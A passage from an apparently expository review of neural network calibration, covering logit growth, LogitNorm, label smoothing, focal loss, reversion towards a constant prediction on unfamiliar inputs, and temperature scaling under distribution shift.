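These medians show how far the logits have grown, but they do not measure overconfidence, because a network can be nearly certain about an easy picture and also be right. On CIFAR-10, a temperature of 2 would halve the median lead to 7.2, and the second-ranked class would still have less than a thousandth of the top class's probability. Ullah and Khojasteh conclude that confidence depends on a model's quality and not on its number of classes, since the Tiny-ImageNet network was more confident than the CIFAR-100 network despite having twice as many classes. Three networks are weak evidence for this, especially as only the Tiny-ImageNet one had been pretrained on a larger dataset.

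### Removing length from the loss

If longer logits cause overconfidence, one remedy is to stop the network from lowering its loss by lengthening them. Wei and colleagues first trained a network on CIFAR-10 with ordinary cross-entropy and found that the logits grew longer during training, both for CIFAR-10 pictures and for house numbers from SVHN, which the network never trained on. In the trained network, the average length was 12.80 for the CIFAR-10 pictures and 10.91 for the house numbers.

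For a given logit vector length and number of classes, confidence is highest when one logit is high and the others are equal. With ten classes, a length of 10.91 allows a confidence of up to 99.99%. Training on familiar pictures therefore gave the network logit vectors long enough to allow near certainty on entirely different kinds of pictures.

Their method, LogitNorm, replaces each logit in the training loss with

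zₖ / (τ‖z‖)

where τ is a constant. The loss is then the same for any length, so training can lower it only by improving the direction. The rescaled logits always have a length of 1/τ. This cannot be too small, because short logits can't produce high probabilities even when their direction is perfect. With ten classes and τ = 1, the loss can never fall below about 0.80, which makes training difficult. Wei and colleagues used τ = 0.04 for CIFAR-10, so that the rescaled length was 25.

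After training, the network computes its confidence from the logits without rescaling them. Their average length was 1.48 for CIFAR-10 pictures and 0.49 for house numbers, a ratio of three to one instead of 1.2 to one. This made unfamiliar pictures easier to recognize by the network's low confidence in them. Wei and colleagues set a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pictures, then tested it on six collections of other pictures. On average, the cross-entropy network wrongly accepted 49.52% of those, and the LogitNorm network 15.65%. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 barely changed, from 94.75% to 94.69%. The improvement was smaller for a network trained on CIFAR-100, where the share of wrongly accepted pictures fell from 79.82% to 58.49%.

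Just shortening the logits does not have this effect. Wei and colleagues also tried adding a length penalty to the ordinary loss. The average lengths fell to 1.90 and 1.74, which are almost equal, and the network wrongly accepted 57.62% of unfamiliar pictures, more than with cross-entropy alone. The benefit comes from the difference in logit length between familiar and unfamiliar pictures. LogitNorm's loss does not explicitly reward this difference, and Wei and colleagues show that it appears but do not prove why.

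The LogitNorm network's confidence was also far too low on familiar pictures. Its ECE on CIFAR-10 was 66.95%, compared with 3.20% for cross-entropy. Logits with a length of 1.48 can't give any of ten classes a probability above about 35%, but the network was right almost 95% of the time. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE to 0.41%, slightly lower than the 0.66% for cross-entropy after the same correction.

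But the temperature that corrects the confidence on familiar pictures also lengthens the logit vectors of unfamiliar ones. If it raised the average length for familiar pictures from 1.48 back to 12.80, the average for house numbers would rise from 0.49 to 4.2, which allows a confidence of up to about 90%. LogitNorm therefore makes familiar and unfamiliar pictures easier to tell apart, but it doesn't guarantee low confidence on the unfamiliar ones once the network is calibrated.

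### Overconfidence without memorization

*Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) shows that overconfidence can arise even when a model cannot fit every training example. The usual explanation, that a network has enough weights to fit every example and then inflates its logits, is therefore incomplete. The paper studies logistic regression, a two-class linear classifier trained with cross-entropy, under conditions that should favor good calibration. The labels come from a logistic model, so the classifier has the correct form, and there are many more examples than weights. The data are not separable, so the loss has its minimum at finite weights.

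The classifier is still overconfident. With d weights and n examples, Bai and colleagues prove that at every confidence level p between 0.5 and 1,

p − accuracy ≈ Cₚ · d/n, with Cₚ > 0

when d and n are both large and d/n is small. The proof also assumes that the inputs follow a normal distribution and that no penalty holds the weights down.

The error has two sources, and both come from estimating the weights with limited data. The estimated logits are slightly too large on average. The estimated direction of the weights is also slightly wrong, so inputs with the same estimated logit have different true ones. Suppose a group of inputs has an estimated logit of 2, which means a confidence of 88.1%, and the true logit is 1.3 for half of them and 2.3 for the other half. The true probabilities are 78.6% and 90.9%, which average 84.7%, so the confidence is 3.4 points too high. The average true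 logit is 1.8, which corresponds to 85.8%, so 2.3 of those points come from the logits being too large. The other 1.1 points come from the spread of the true logits. The curve that turns logits into probabilities flattens towards the top, so a logit below the average lowers the average probability more than one equally far above it raises it.

In simulations with 100 weights, the classifier was overconfident even with 10,000 examples, and more so with fewer. Bai and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on 25,000 images from five classes of CIFAR-10, with each image represented by 3,072 numbers. It was overconfident when trained on the real labels, and even more so on artificial labels drawn from a model of the same form as the regression.

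Overconfidence can therefore arise simply because training treats estimated weights as exact, even without memorization, unlimited growth of the weights or a model of the wrong form. This strengthens MacKay's case for averaging over plausible weights. The usual explanation may still hold for large networks, though, because the effect Bai and colleagues describe shrinks as data accumulate, while on separable data the weights grow for as long as training continues.

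They also show that whether the classifier is overconfident or underconfident depends on the shape of the curve that maps logits to probabilities. With an unusual curve that steepens before it flattens, the classifier was slightly underconfident, but only at confidence levels between about 50% and 51%.

### Weight decay, label smoothing and focal loss

Weight decay adds a penalty to the loss proportional to the squared length of the weights, which pulls larger weights harder towards zero. The pressure to enlarge the logits weakens as confidence rises, so the two forces balance at a finite size. For example, suppose a single weight w is also the lead on the only training example, and the penalty is λw²/2. With λ = 0.01, training settles at w = 3.4 and a confidence of 96.6%. Reducing λ to 0.001 raises these to 5.2 and 99.5%.

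Guo and colleagues found that adding weight decay kept improving the calibration of their 110-layer ResNet well past the amount that gave the best accuracy. An engineer who chooses the amount by accuracy alone will therefore tend to choose too little for calibration. Guo and colleagues also note that the best ImageNet networks of 2015 used at most a tenth as much weight decay as earlier ones.

Label smoothing changes the labels instead. In the version that Mukhoti and colleagues tested, the correct class has a target of 95% instead of 100%, and the other classes share the remaining 5%. The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match these targets. With ten classes, this happens when the correct class's logit is about 5.1 higher than each of the others. A larger gap raises the loss, so training no longer pushes the logits towards infinity.

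Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy loss by a factor that shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the correct class:

loss = −(1 − p)^γ log p

Under focal loss with γ = 3, an example whose correct class has a probability of 10% affects the last layer's weights about 1.3 times as strongly as under cross-entropy. At 90%, the effect is 0.4% as strong. Training therefore concentrates on examples that the network gets wrong, and the rest have almost no effect. Label smoothing stops the logits from growing, but focal loss only slows their growth, because it still reaches its minimum only at a probability of 1. For a single example with γ = 3, the correct logit's lead over the others eventually grows a quarter as fast as under cross-entropy.

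Mukhoti and colleagues compared the three losses on pictures and on sentences from film reviews, varying γ between 3 and 5 for each example. The table gives the ECE, with the value after temperature scaling in brackets:

| Network and data | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 4.35% (1.35%) | 2.96% (1.67%) | 1.55% (0.95%) |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 17.52% (3.42%) | 7.81% (4.01%) | 4.50% (2.00%) |
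| ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet | 15.32% (5.48%) | 15.23% (6.51%) | 1.76% (1.76%) |
| Tree-LSTM, film reviews | 7.37% (2.62%) | 4.84% (4.11%) | 9.19% (1.83%) |

Focal loss was best on all three image datasets, but it was worst on film reviews before temperature scaling. Its best temperature on the reviews was 0.7, which indicates that the network was underconfident. Label smoothing also led to underconfidence on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, cross-entropy with temperature scaling had a lower ECE than focal loss or label smoothing without it. For data similar to the training set, an engineer can therefore get much of the benefit by applying temperature scaling after training.

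Better calibration on familiar pictures didn't always make unfamiliar ones easier to detect. Mukhoti and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet and a wider, shallower one on CIFAR-10, then tested how well the networks' uncertainty separated CIFAR-10 pictures from pictures of house numbers. Focal loss raised the 110-layer network's score from 61.7% to 90.8% and the wider network's from 96.8% to 98.3%, where 50% is chance. Label smoothing raised the 110-layer network's score to 68.7% but lowered the wider network's to 84.6%.

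A related loss called squentropy adds the average square of the wrong classes' logits to cross-entropy. This keeps those logits near zero, although the correct logit can still grow. In *Cut your Losses with Squentropy*, Hui, Belkin and Wright (2023) found that models trained with squentropy had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than those trained with either cross-entropy or a squared-error loss on 26 of 32 tasks.

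*The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi, 2026) gives a theory of methods that penalize logits directly, such as label smoothing. Any such penalty that curves upwards gives each example's logit a finite target. A linear classifier usually can't make every logit match the target exactly, so training clusters the logits as tightly around the target as the data allow. Weight decay instead limits the weights as a whole and sets no target for individual examples.

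Beck and colleagues show that the direction of the weights determines how tightly the logits cluster, while the length moves the cluster towards the target. In their experiments, even a weak penalty changed the direction abruptly compared with no penalty. Strengthening it further barely affected the direction but changed the length considerably. Beyond a certain point, the strength of the penalty mainly affects confidence and has little effect on the answers. The theory covers only linear classifiers. Beck and colleagues confirmed its main predictions on the features of a trained ResNet but kept those features fixed.

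Methods that restrain the logits may help explain why some recent image networks are underconfident. Hekler and colleagues list regularization, the general name for such methods, as a possible cause, along with network design and the scale of pretraining. They did not train networks to test these causes separately.

### The limit remains

All these methods can reduce the scale of a ReLU network's logits. Like a higher temperature, smaller logits delay the point at which the network becomes nearly certain, but they do not change the limit its confidence approaches.

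Label smoothing sets a target only for the training examples. In a ten-class ReLU network without bias terms, doubling an input exactly doubles its logits. If label smoothing has brought a training example to its target confidence of 95%, doubling that example raises the confidence to 99.97%. LogitNorm doesn't prevent this increase either, because the trained network computes its confidence from the original logits, which keep growing as the input is scaled up.

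## Do strange inputs always make networks more confident?

Strange inputs do not always make networks more confident. A photograph or a sentence cannot be scaled up without limit, and when one is unusual in some other way, a network is often less confident than on familiar data. In many experiments, as inputs become stranger, the network's predictions drift towards the single output that would be its best guess if it ignored the input. For a classifier with balanced classes, that output gives every class equal probability. The drift is usually incomplete and has exceptions, so a network can still be overconfident even when its confidence falls.

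### Lower confidence, but still high

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) compared the confidence of ordinary classifiers on familiar test data and on data from other sources. The last column of the table shows how often a randomly chosen familiar input received higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

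| Training set | Unfamiliar inputs | Average confidence on them | Familiar input ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 77% | 97% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 56% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | Random noise | 77% | 88% |
| MNIST | Printed characters | 92% | 85% |
| MNIST | Random noise | 91% | 90% |

Networks tend to be less confident about unfamiliar inputs than familiar ones, so low confidence is a useful sign that an input is unfamiliar. But their confidence on unfamiliar inputs is still far above the 10% or 1% that an even spread over 10 or 100 classes would give. For example, a network that is 99.9% confident about familiar digits and 91% confident about noise ranks them correctly but is still badly overconfident about the noise.

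Confidence was a much weaker sign of unfamiliar data when that data resembled the training data. A network that labels the parts of speech in newspaper text had an average confidence of 93% on weblogs, and it was more confident about a newspaper word than a weblog word only 61% of the time. Some of its confidence on weblogs was justified, since the words in them still have correct labels.

### The best guess without an input

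Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, propose that lower confidence is one case of a more general pattern. As inputs with many dimensions become more unusual, they argue, a network's predictions tend towards the "optimal constant solution". This is the single output f that gives the lowest average loss over the N training labels:

f* = the f that minimizes (1/N) Σᵢ loss(f, yᵢ)

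With cross-entropy, a constant prediction that gives class k probability pₖ has an average loss of −Σₖ qₖ log pₖ, where qₖ is the share of training examples in class k. This loss is lowest when pₖ = qₖ for every class. With K equally common classes, the best constant prediction is therefore 1/K for each class, the same uniform distribution that Hein and colleagues require far from the data.

When the classes are unbalanced, the constant prediction can itself be confident. If 95% of the scans in a training set are healthy, the best guess without looking at a scan is "healthy" with 95% probability. A network that reverted completely to this constant would make that prediction for every strange scan.

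The constant depends on the loss. For a network that predicts a number and is trained with squared error, it is the average training label. Some networks also predict a variance, which describes how far the true value may lie from the predicted number. For these networks, the constant is the average and variance of all the training labels. Reverting to it should increase the predicted variance, because labels vary more across the whole training set than among similar inputs.

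### Testing the pattern on eight datasets

Kang and colleagues trained convolutional networks on seven image datasets and a transformer on one dataset of product reviews. The unusual test inputs included noisy and blurred photographs, sketches of familiar objects, skin images from patients in other countries, and reviews by new users. Across the datasets, they used three losses: cross-entropy, squared error, and the loss for predicting a number with a variance.

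To measure how unusual each test set was, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell its inputs from training inputs. Each test set's score was the average probability that the classifier gave to the right source. A score of 0.5 means the classifier could not tell the two apart, and a score of 1 means it separated them perfectly. As the score rose, the main network's predictions moved closer to the optimal constant, and this trend was fairly consistent across losses, architectures and kinds of shift.

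For classifiers, the distance to the constant was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. With ten balanced classes, a prediction that gives 99% to one class and splits the rest evenly is 2.22 from the constant. Lowering the confidence to 72% reduces the distance to 1.09, and spreading the probability evenly across all ten classes reduces it to zero. Confidence can therefore still be 72% after the distance has halved, so movement towards the constant is weak evidence that confidence is as low as it should be.

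The text experiment is also limited because Kang and colleagues kept only the new users' reviews that the network had misclassified, to make the shift larger. Hendrycks and Gimpel had found that networks are usually less confident when they are wrong, so this selection may have produced part of the drift. The score also measures how recognizable a test set is, which can differ from how hard it is. Kang and colleagues point out that a test set containing only one kind of training image would get a high score even if the network handled it well.

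### Why the features shrink

The explanation that Kang and colleagues offer concerns the direction of a network's features. A layer multiplies its incoming features φ by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b, called biases, and applies a function such as ReLU:

output = ReLU(Wφ + b)

The size of Wφ depends on the direction of φ as well as its length. Suppose a layer multiplies the first of two features by 3 and the second by 0. A familiar input with features (2, 0) produces 6. A strange input with features (0.2, 1.99) has the same length but produces only 0.6. If these numbers were one class's lead over another, the confidence would be 99.8% for the familiar input and 65% for the strange one. If a later layer reduced the 0.6 to 0.06, confidence on the strange input would fall to about 51%.

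Kang and colleagues measured each part of this process in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using rotated digits and noisy photographs. As the inputs became more unusual, a smaller share of their features lay in the directions to which the weights respond most strongly. Wφ shrank in the later layers, and the effect grew from layer to layer. When Wφ is small, the biases largely determine the output. To isolate the effect of the biases, the researchers replaced the signal entering a late layer with zero, and the output was close to the optimal constant.

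The same trends appeared in a 50-layer ResNet given sketches and other artistic versions of ImageNet objects, and in smaller networks with batch normalization, layer normalization or neither. Layer normalization keeps the overall size of the features constant but not their direction, so their product with the next layer's weights, Wφ, can still be small if the two are poorly aligned. *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) had already reported that the features of unfamiliar inputs gather near a single point, and used the distance from that point to detect such inputs.

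The exceptions also fit this explanation. When Kang and colleagues altered handwritten digits to mislead the network, its predictions moved further from the constant, and the features were larger than usual in every layer. Such alterations can push the features into closer alignment with the weights. This would also explain how Hein and colleagues were able to search for and find noise images that produced near-certain predictions.

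Another exception arose without a deliberate search. When photographs of faces were blurred, the predictions of a network that estimates age moved towards the constant. When researchers instead added impulse noise, which changes scattered pixels to extreme values, the network's features grew and its predictions moved away from the constant. It also predicted higher ages, perhaps because it had learned to associate uneven texture with wrinkles. An unusual input can therefore contain a strong version of something the network learned to detect.

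### What the theory proves

Kang and colleagues also analyzed a simplified case in which deep ReLU networks without biases sort inputs of limited size into two classes. They assume training by gradient descent with infinitely small steps, which favours small weights that still separate the training examples by a clear margin. In a sufficiently deep and wide network, each layer's weights then respond almost entirely to a single direction in the layer's input.

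Familiar inputs must keep large features through every layer, or the network could not separate the classes by that margin. For other inputs, the theorem shows that if their features have only a small component along the important direction in any one layer, the final output is also small, apart from an error term that depends on depth. The theorem does not prove that unusual inputs meet this condition. Kang and colleagues expect them to because training never adjusts the weights for such inputs, and measurements in the networks they tested support that expectation.

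They then add a single bias to the last layer. The bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (each +1 or −1) of the training examples closest to the boundary between the classes. If those examples are split equally between the classes, the labels cancel and the bias is zero, which corresponds to 50% confidence. If the mix near the boundary differs from the mix in the whole training set, the bias may not match the optimal constant.

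Real shifts can also be too mild for a theorem about extreme ones to apply. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) designed a test to detect harmful shifts for transformers that classify table rows using labelled examples in their input. The test relies on the network being less certain about shifted rows than about familiar ones. They proved that the test's signal appears, on average, when the shift is severe enough, but the proof's condition failed on all ten benchmarks where they estimated it. When they measured the underlying effect directly, it appeared on nine of the ten.

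### Why softmax confidence often works

Shrinking features lower confidence only if the output layer gives the classes nearly equal probabilities when features are small. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, found that trained networks usually have such an output layer. Its biases tend to be small, and the weight vectors for the classes have similar lengths and point in directions spread roughly evenly around the origin. Feature vectors that are short or point between these directions then produce low confidence.

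They summarize the effect in a simplified formula for confidence with K classes:

confidence = 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−s (1/(K − 1) + c)))

Let s be the length of the final feature vector and c be how well its direction matches that of the nearest class, with 1 for a perfect match. With ten classes, s = 10 and c = 1 give a confidence of 99.99%. Halving only s lowers it to 96.6%, and halving only c lowers it to 98.0%. Halving both lowers it to 70%, so a network can be much less confident about an input whose features are both weaker and in an unfamiliar combination than about an input with only one of these changes.

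Pearce and colleagues tested the role of the output layer by fixing its weights in several arrangements and training the rest of a small network to recognize three digits. Accuracy was about 99.5% in every case. But confidence separated digits from pictures of clothing well only when the output weights were evenly spread or learned during training. The researchers also gave a digit network more than 100 million random black-and-white patterns. The patterns it classified most confidently all contained traces of digits, which suggests that the network had filtered out most of what was irrelevant to its task.

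Pearce and colleagues also estimated why this filtering sometimes fails. They trained 18-layer ResNets on five image datasets and tested each network on the other four. A score based on the spread of the softmax probabilities averaged 88.4%, where 100% means perfect separation of familiar and unfamiliar images. They attributed 7.4 of the missing 11.6 points to feature overlap, where familiar and unfamiliar images have nearly the same final features. The other 4.2 points they attributed to two causes combined: unfamiliar images having final features in high-confidence regions beyond those of the training data, and ambiguity between the training classes.

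Overlap was the main problem for some networks but not others. The network trained on clothing lost 9.7 points to extrapolation and ambiguity and only 1.5 to overlap, while the one trained on CIFAR-100 lost 2.0 to extrapolation and ambiguity and 17.5 to overlap. Networks first trained on ImageNet avoided nearly all of both losses on other tasks. These scores measure only how well a network ranks inputs, and Pearce and colleagues note that their results do not concern calibration.

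### Abstaining by default

If a network tends towards a known output on strange inputs, an engineer can try to choose a loss that makes this output cautious. Kang and colleagues tested this on a task where a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4 and abstaining scores 0. If the probability of being right is p, answering scores p − 4(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 80%.

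They trained one network to predict the reward for each possible action and then choose the action with the highest prediction. With ten balanced classes, a fixed guess is right one time in ten, so its average reward is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

The optimal constant is therefore −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining, so a network that reverts to it will abstain. An ordinary classifier has no such default because its training labels never include "abstain". It chooses a class even when it gives every class the same probability.

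On four image datasets, the two kinds of network earned similar rewards on familiar pictures. As the pictures became more unusual, the reward-predicting network abstained more often and outearned the ordinary classifier, which almost never abstained, by a growing margin. It also came fairly close to an idealized method that used labelled examples of the unusual pictures to set its confidence. The comparison shows that the choice of loss matters, but the ordinary classifier was a weak baseline. Kang and colleagues did not make it abstain whenever its confidence fell below 80%, and they say their method is probably not the best available. Language models can also fall back on a default answer when a question is unfamiliar.

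### How both results can be true

Reversion to a constant and the theorem of Hein and colleagues describe different ways of moving away from the data. Kang and colleagues studied inputs of roughly ordinary size whose content was unusual. Hein and colleagues kept an input's direction fixed and increased its size without limit. A ReLU network without biases can do both, because its logits grow in proportion to its input. Suppose that such a network has two classes, and that one leads the other by 8 for a familiar image but by only 0.5 for a strange one. Scaling up the strange image has the following effect:

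| Input | Lead | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | 8 | 99.97% |
| Strange image | 0.5 | 62% |
| Strange image × 10 | 5 | 99.3% |
| Strange image × 20 | 10 | 99.995% |

The weak match between the strange image and the weights lowers its confidence at ordinary size, but only delays the approach to certainty.

Pearce and colleagues argue that simple diagrams have made scaled-up inputs seem more typical than they are. When an input has only two numbers, increasing them is the most obvious way to leave the training data. A photograph has thousands of numbers within a fixed range, and it can become unusual in many ways without those numbers getting larger. But staying within that range doesn't guarantee low confidence, as Hein and colleagues found with noise clipped to permitted pixel values.

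The number of dimensions may also matter because it affects how much a network's predictions vary between inputs. Ziomek and colleagues studied idealized, infinitely wide networks, whose average prediction for a new input depends on a measure of its similarity to each training example. Their analysis suggests that, with very many dimensions, this measure is almost constant for inputs of moderate size. The predictions would then be almost constant too, even in a network whose predictions can grow without limit for large enough inputs.

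*Exactness at Inference* predicts that outputs will diverge in networks that can return any number and have no normalization, and converge where softmax, normalization or high-dimensional inputs limit them. This works for numerical predictions but does not settle whether a classifier becomes more confident. Softmax keeps every probability between 0 and 1, but both 100% for one class and an even spread across classes fall within that limit. To predict a classifier's confidence, we also need to know whether the input has grown larger or only changed in content.

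The paper adds that convergence can be the more dangerous outcome because people are less likely to suspect a plausible average than an absurdly large number. This is a serious problem for a network that predicts only a number, such as a person's age, because users can't tell from an average age that the network has fallen back on it. With a classifier, users can see the uncertainty when the probabilities are spread evenly across the classes.

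### Confidence can fall too little

Lower confidence prevents overconfidence only if it falls far enough to match accuracy. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) found that average confidence was higher than accuracy on naturally shifted data. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, measured the difference on two datasets that Kang and colleagues had also used. The networks learn broad categories from some of their subtypes and then classify pictures of subtypes that were missing from training. These are the results for an 18-layer ResNet:

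| Dataset | Subtypes | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 categories of living things | Seen | 90.1% | 94.0% |
| 17 categories of living things | Unseen | 61.4% | 86.0% |
| 26 categories of objects | Seen | 84.1% | 90.0% |
| 26 categories of objects | Unseen | 46.5% | 74.6% |

In both cases, confidence moved in the direction Kang and colleagues describe. But for living things, accuracy fell by 28.7 points and confidence by only 8.0, so the gap between them grew from 3.9 to 24.6 points.

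Su and colleagues visibly corrupted pictures of the seen living things until a 50-layer ResNet lost as much accuracy on them as it did on the unseen subtypes. The corruption lowered average confidence by 19.0 points, compared with 8.9 for the unseen subtypes. A score based on distance in the network's feature space did slightly worse than chance at picking out the unseen subtypes. The network had learned only the broad categories, so a new kind of animal could have much the same features as the familiar ones, in which case shrinking features could not lower confidence much.

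## How does calibration change when the data shift?

Calibration usually gets worse when the data shift, because accuracy falls faster than confidence. Temperature scaling corrects only part of this gap, because the temperature that works best on familiar data is too low for shifted data, where the network makes more mistakes. Networks that start from large pretrained models stay better calibrated, and so do averages of several networks. In most of these comparisons, the original labels still apply to the shifted data, so researchers can compare a network's accuracy with its confidence.

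### Distorted pictures and scrambled advertising data

Ovadia and colleagues trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet. They distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each, giving 80 shifted test sets per network. They also trained a network on 37 million online ads to predict whether a user would click on an ad. To shift these data, they replaced entries in the 26 categorical columns with random values, which imitates categories appearing and disappearing over time.

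The comparison included temperature scaling, deep ensembles of ten networks, and dropout, which averages predictions from many passes, each with randomly chosen units switched off. The table gives each method's ECE, including the lower and upper quartiles across the shifted test sets.

| Data | Shifted test sets | No correction | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
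| CIFAR-10 | Lower quartile | 5.7% | 2.2% | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Median | 12.7% | 4.9% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Upper quartile | 28.8% | 18.0% | 17.4% | 11.0% |
| ImageNet | Lower quartile | 5.7% | 3.1% | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| ImageNet | Median | 10.2% | 7.2% | 4.3% | 3.2% |
| ImageNet | Upper quartile | 16.4% | 12.9% | 10.9% | 5.3% |
| Advertising | Lower quartile | 4.1% | 5.5% | 4.3% | 4.4% |
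| Advertising | Median | 9.7% | 11.3% | 8.5% | 10.0% |
| Advertising | Upper quartile | 13.5% | 14.9% | 11.6% | 14.1% |

ECE generally rose with the strength of the shift, so the lower quartile roughly represents mild shifts and the upper quartile severe ones, though a weak distortion of one kind can harm calibration more than a strong distortion of another.

On images, temperature scaling lowered calibration error at all three quartiles compared with the uncorrected network, but it removed a smaller share of the error under severe shift. On CIFAR-10, it removed 61% of the expected calibration error (ECE) at the lower quartile and 38% at the upper one, doing slightly better than the ensemble at the lower quartile and much worse at the upper one. Ovadia and colleagues also trained single networks with twice as many filters, but these were no better calibrated under medium or strong shift,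 so the ensemble's advantage doesn't seem to come from having more weights. Five networks were enough to get most of the ensemble's benefit.

On the advertising data, however, temperature scaling was worse at all three quartiles than no correction, and the ensemble's ECE was about the same as the uncorrected network's. Temperature scaling may have done worse because the network was slightly underconfident on familiar data. The fitted temperature would then be below 1 and would raise confidence everywhere, including on shifted data where confidence was already too high.

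Two methods that need less computation treated only the last layer's weights as uncertain. On CIFAR-10, their upper quartiles were 29.2% and 27.5%, about the same as with no correction. On ImageNet, they were 12.3% and 14.8%, somewhat better than the 16.4% with no correction.

### Why one temperature is not enough

A simple case shows how the best temperature depends on accuracy. Suppose a network has two classes, its chosen class leads the other by the same amount g on every input, and it is right on a share a of the inputs. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when confidence equals accuracy, which happens at

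T = g / log(a / (1 − a))

If the data shift and accuracy falls, the same temperature remains correct only if the lead falls in proportion to log(a / (1 − a)). In this example, it falls too little:

| Data | Lead | Accuracy | Original confidence | Confidence at T = 1.82 | Best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 4 | 90% | 98.2% | 90.0% | 1.82 |
| Shifted | 3 | 60% | 95.3% | 83.9% | 7.40 |

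The network is less confident on the shifted data, and temperature scaling reduces its overconfidence from 35 to 24 points. The old temperature would still be correct only if the lead had fallen to 0.74. Using a temperature of 7.40 for all data would correct the network's confidence on the shifted data but lower it to 63% on familiar data, which is 27 points too low.

The same dependence on accuracy appears in a real network. Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, built several calibration sets from ordinary ImageNet pictures, varying the share that a 152-layer ResNet misclassified. The network was right on about 79% of the original set. Temperatures fitted on sets where its accuracy was similar worked well on ordinary test pictures, while those fitted on sets where its accuracy was very different worked worse. All the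 pictures came from the same source, so a difference in accuracy was enough to make a temperature unsuitable.

Zou and colleagues also propose a remedy that uses two temperatures. They fit one on the ordinary calibration set and the other on a hard set with ten wrong answers for every right one. For a new collection of pictures, the method divides the network's average confidence on them by its average confidence on the calibration set. The lower this ratio, the more weight the hard set's temperature receives. The table gives the ResNet's ECE on four collections:

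| Pictures | No correction | One temperature | Two temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs of ImageNet classes | 9.5% | 4.4% | 3.6% |
| Sketches | 24.6% | 15.8% | 10.4% |
| Artistic renditions | 17.9% | 10.5% | 6.7% |
| Photographs chosen to defeat a ResNet | 50.9% | 42.6% | 38.1% |

Engineers can also create their own shifted data. In *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021) corrupt labelled calibration pictures at several strengths and fit a temperature for each. They then use the temperature from the strength at which the model's average confidence is closest to that on the new, unlabelled pictures. In one test, they matched elastically distorted ImageNet pictures to pixelated calibration pictures, and the strength with the closest average confidence also gave the lowest calibration error.

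Both remedies use average confidence to estimate how much accuracy the network has lost, but this estimate can be wrong. Su and colleagues found that unseen subtypes can lower a ResNet's confidence much less than corruption that reduces its accuracy by the same amount. A method that relies on average confidence would therefore underestimate the accuracy lost on unseen subtypes and set the temperature too low.

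Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, point out that a single temperature above 1 lowers confidence in every answer, right or wrong, including correct answers about which the network was already too unsure. They train a small additional network to choose a temperature for each input from its features.

This only works if the features contain some sign that an answer is likely to be wrong. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports that temperature scaling did not help small models that answer questions about degraded images, and notes that the method cannot create a missing signal. If a model has the same confidence in every answer, temperature scaling can calibrate it but cannot help anyone pick out the wrong answers.

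### Newer networks and real shifts

Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that newer, more accurate networks were often worse calibrated than older ones. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) examined 180 image classifiers and found that this was no longer generally true. The most recent designs were among the best calibrated, especially those without convolutions, such as vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and process them as a sequence. Their calibration also worsened less under shift, although most of the classifiers still became more overconfident as the shift grew.

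Roschewitz and colleagues then tested whether such findings hold for shifts that occur in practice. They trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks:

| Task | What differs in the shifted test data |
|---|---|
| Breast density in mammograms | Other scanners, or another type of image |
| Disease in chest X-rays | Scanners, patients and how common disease is |
| Diabetic eye disease | Country and equipment, from good scanners to phone cameras |
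| Tissue samples | Two new hospitals with different staining |
| Wildlife photographs | Camera locations and how common each animal is |
| 17 categories of living things | Subtypes missing from training |
| 30 categories of objects | Subtypes missing from training |
| 345 kinds of object in photographs | Sketches, clip art, paintings and other styles |

For each task, they trained six network designs from random weights and fine-tuned four foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of data. On the four medical tasks, they added a fifth foundation model, pretrained on biomedical images and text. They trained every network with each of five losses and compared ten ways of correcting its confidence after training.

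Roschewitz and colleagues found that classifiers that started from foundation models were better calibrated on both familiar and shifted data, whichever correction was used. To see whether size explained this, they compared a vision transformer trained from random weights with one of the same design that started from a foundation model. The pretrained one was better calibrated, so the gain came from pretraining. Among networks trained from random weights, calibration tended to worsen with size.

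Pretraining may help partly because it makes the shift smaller. Some of these foundation models were trained on images from the web, where sketches and clip art are common, so a classifier fine-tuned only on photographs may have started from a model already trained on many drawings. This is less likely to explain the gains on medical scans, which are rarer in general image collections.

### Lower confidence on shifted data has a cost

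One of the five losses combined label smoothing with entropy regularisation, which rewards the network for spreading its probability more widely. Among networks trained from random weights and not corrected after training, this combination gave the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) under shift on seven of the eight tasks. It halved the ECE compared with ordinary cross-entropy on the two tasks with unseen subtypes. Label smoothing and entropy regularisation were each less consistent alone.

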